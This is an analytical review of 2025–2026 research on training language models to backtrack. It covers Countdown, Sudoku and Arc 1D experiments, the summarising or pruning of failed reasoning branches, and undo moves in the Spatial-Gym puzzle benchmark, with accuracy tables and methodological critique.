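In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used programs to write the training traces so that they could control the number of abandoned branches exactly. They define a trace with k backtracks as one that enters a wrong branch k times, each time returning to the most recent valid decision and then resuming the correct path. One trace is for Countdown, a game that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, here 124. It begins with 47 − 27 = 20 and 20 × 10 = 200. The next step, 200 − 47 = 153, misses the target, so the trace goes back to 200 and continues with 200 − 76 = 124.

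They fine-tuned small models on such traces and then applied reinforcement learning. Besides Countdown, they used Sudoku and Arc 1D, where the model must find the rule that turns one row of coloured cells into another. The table gives the final accuracy of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

| Backtracks per training trace | Arc 1D, 3B | Arc 1D, 7B | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 7B | Sudoku, 3B | Sudoku, 7B |
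|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 94.1% | 38.9% | 38.6% | 14.4% | 11.8% |
| One | 86.9% | 92.1% | 69.7% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 89.3% | 60.8% | 57.7% | 28.9% | 32.1% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 91.4% | 32.4% | 31.4% | 0.0% | 28.0% |

For the two Qwen models, the best number of backtracks was zero on Arc 1D, one on Countdown and five on Sudoku. For Llama3.2-3B, the third model in the experiment, it was ten on Sudoku and the same as for the Qwen models on the other two tasks. The Countdown result also held for the newer Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 47.6 per cent with one backtrack, 35.2 per cent with none and 29.3 per cent with three.

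Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking. They tested only three tasks, which is few for a general rule, and the tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty. The smaller model's two zeros on Sudoku probably reflect training runs that collapsed, since the larger model did well with the same data. Still, the gain from backtracking on Countdown is large and appears in four models. Every training trace ended in the correct solution, so the gain must come from what the backtracking added.

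Including one backtrack in the data may help partly by making the model more likely to keep trying. On Countdown, the smaller Qwen model's outputs averaged 109 tokens with the error-free data and 796 with the one-backtrack data. That tendency would explain why a branch that only delays the answer in its own trace can help a model on other problems.

Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned models on short traces from an earlier version of the same model. On all but one of the tasks they compared, traces that ended in wrong answers prepared models for reinforcement learning much as traces that ended in correct answers did. But when they paired each question with the trace for a different question, reinforcement learning barely worked.

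In a preliminary test on MATH, a model with half a billion parameters scored 25.7 per cent after training on traces with one backtrack each, and 20.8 per cent after training on traces with none. The traces without backtracking were the dataset's own solutions. A much larger model made the others by rewriting those solutions to add an error and a recovery, and its rewriting may also have improved them in other ways.

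### Keeping the lesson and dropping the text

Several methods from 2026 try to preserve what a failed attempt revealed without keeping all of its text. Summaries of failed branches gave mixed results in Feng and colleagues' editing experiment, where the models had not been trained to use them. The newer methods train the model to work either with such a record or without one.

Beresnev and colleagues trained their backtracking models on failed branches that an exact checker had identified. They compared these models with ones that had trained only on correct paths:

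| Task | Correct paths only | With failed branches |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a route through a hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| Blocksworld (planning how to restack blocks) | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The graph task shows most clearly why backtracking matters. The model is given only the moves available from its current position, so it can't rule out beforehand that a legal move will lead to a dead end several steps later.

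The failed branches may not account for all of these gains, because the training also added new successful paths and repeated rounds of practice. The model could solve nearly 700 Blocksworld tasks only with this training, but backtracking helped in just over 11 per cent of them. In the rest, the training seems to have improved the model's forward steps. Three training passes over the failed branches instead of one made the model's backtracks more accurate, but usually lowered the share of Sudoku puzzles it solved.

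On Sudoku, replacing a deleted branch with a short note about its failure improved performance, which isolates the benefit of recording the failure. But no condition kept the whole branch in the input, so the experiment doesn't show whether deleting the text helped.

Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, compare keeping the reasoning text with dropping it. They split a million mathematics traces at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", labelled each piece a "try", and had a larger model write a short "outcome" for it. A typical try was 689 tokens long, and its outcome was 103. Models trained on this format learned to alternate between tries and outcomes.

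With all the text still in place, the format raised Llama-Nemotron-8B's average on seven sets of mathematics problems from 71.0 to 73.6 per cent, and that of a Qwen2.5-7B model from 63.6 to 68.7 per cent. About nine tenths of the Qwen model's gain came from 11 more correct answers on two small competition sets. As a control, Llama-Nemotron-8B was also trained with meaningless filler of the same length in place of the outcomes. It averaged 72.2 per cent, so roughly half of its gain did not depend on the content of the outcomes.

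Sarwar and colleagues then trained the model to continue without access to its earlier tries, and deleted each try as soon as its outcome was complete. This saved about 85 per cent of the context, but average accuracy fell from 73.6 to 67.2 per cent, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 63.3 to 46.7 per cent. The full text contained useful information that the summaries did not preserve, but this does not show that failed attempts were useful, because a try contains all the working between two pauses, most of which may be sound. Sarwar and colleagues attribute the loss partly to cuts that fell in the middle of a calculation and to summaries that missed the conclusion. A fairer test of abandoned branches would delete only the tries that the model had rejected.

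*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps text from failed attempts in the model's input while it explores and removes that text when the model has to answer new questions. The model attempts each training problem many times. The input for each new attempt includes the end of the previous answer, a verdict on it and any other feedback, such as the output of a failed software test. The model starts afresh every five attempts so that it does not keep revising one bad idea.

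Over 24 attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and science, Qwen3-8B solved 80.8 per cent of the problems at least once, compared with 77.4 per cent when its attempts were independent. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the figures were 84.5 and 78.2 per cent. To isolate the failed text, Chen and colleagues removed the previous answer and kept the feedback:

| Model | Previous answer and feedback | Feedback only |
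|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 79.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 84.5% | 82.5% |

The text of the failed answer therefore helped a little, although each figure comes from a single run. This measure counts only whether a model ever solves a problem, so it mostly reflects attempts that follow a failure. Keeping three earlier attempts instead of one did not help further.

The feedback here came from a reliable check and the model had many chances to use it, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the experiments in which a wrong draft in the prompt lowered accuracy. A model that could see its previous wrong answer repeated it 62.8 per cent of the time without feedback and 35.9 per cent of the time with it.

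After the exploration stage, Chen and colleagues trained the model to answer without the memory. The model with the memory in its input acted as teacher to a student, the same model without the memory. The student wrote an answer, and training moved the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. Accuracy on separate test problems rose from 59.4 to 64.7 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 59.9 to 63.0 per cent for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct.

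For comparison, they fine-tuned the models on correct answers from the same exploration, rewritten to remove every reference to earlier attempts. Those models scored 58.2 per cent, slightly below where they had started. Clean solutions were not enough, but the gap between the two procedures does not measure the value of the failed attempts, because the procedures also train the model differently. Exploration also continues after a success, so the teacher's memory sometimes held a correct answer. The student's answers became 1.6 times as long as before training, and across the methods in the study, larger gains went with longer answers. The model may have learned to reason for longer more than it learned any particular lesson from its failures.

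### Letting a model undo its moves

A program can also let a model backtrack without training it to. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Spatial-Gym, a set of puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid. The path must reach the end point and obey rules such as passing through every dot or separating stones of different colours. Eight open models each attempted 500 puzzles one move at a time, with and without the option to undo earlier moves.

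When allowed to backtrack, some of the weaker models solved between 1.1 and 2.7 percentage points more puzzles, while stronger ones solved between 1.8 and 5.8 points fewer. The largest loss was for gpt-oss-120b, which had been the best model without backtracking, at 16.0 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for humans. The gains amount to between 5 and 14 puzzles out of 500, so the smallest could be due to chance. The largest loss, at 29 puzzles, is less likely to be.

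Yet every model reached the end point more often when it could undo moves. For gpt-oss-120b the share rose from 85 to 94 per cent, and for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 50 to 88 per cent. The test's design helps explain why this did not produce more solutions. A model can go back when it has no legal move left, but an attempt ends as soon as the path reaches the end point, so the model can undo a rule violation only if it detects it before then.

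Kaesberg and colleagues also found that models used backtracking to shorten their paths rather than to explore alternatives. A program that takes the shortest route and ignores most of the rules solves 6.4 per cent of the puzzles. Moving closer to that strategy would help a model that scores below 6.4 per cent and harm one that scores above it, which matches the split between weak and strong models.

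Backtracking itself may not have caused the loss for gpt-oss-120b. The model rarely backtracked, typically making only about 1.2 times as many moves as its final path contained. It had also lost 5.6 points when the task changed from writing a whole path at once to choosing one move at a time, so it may be sensitive to any change in format.

Kaesberg and colleagues cite earlier work by Qin and colleagues (2025) in which backtracking helped on Sudoku but hurt on Countdown. Cai and colleagues found a large gain on Countdown, and their training experiments suggest how both results can hold. Compared with demonstrations that had no backtracks, demonstrations with one made both Qwen2.5 models more accurate on Countdown, while demonstrations with three made them less accurate. Whether backtracking appears to help on a task can therefore depend on how much of it the experiment includes.
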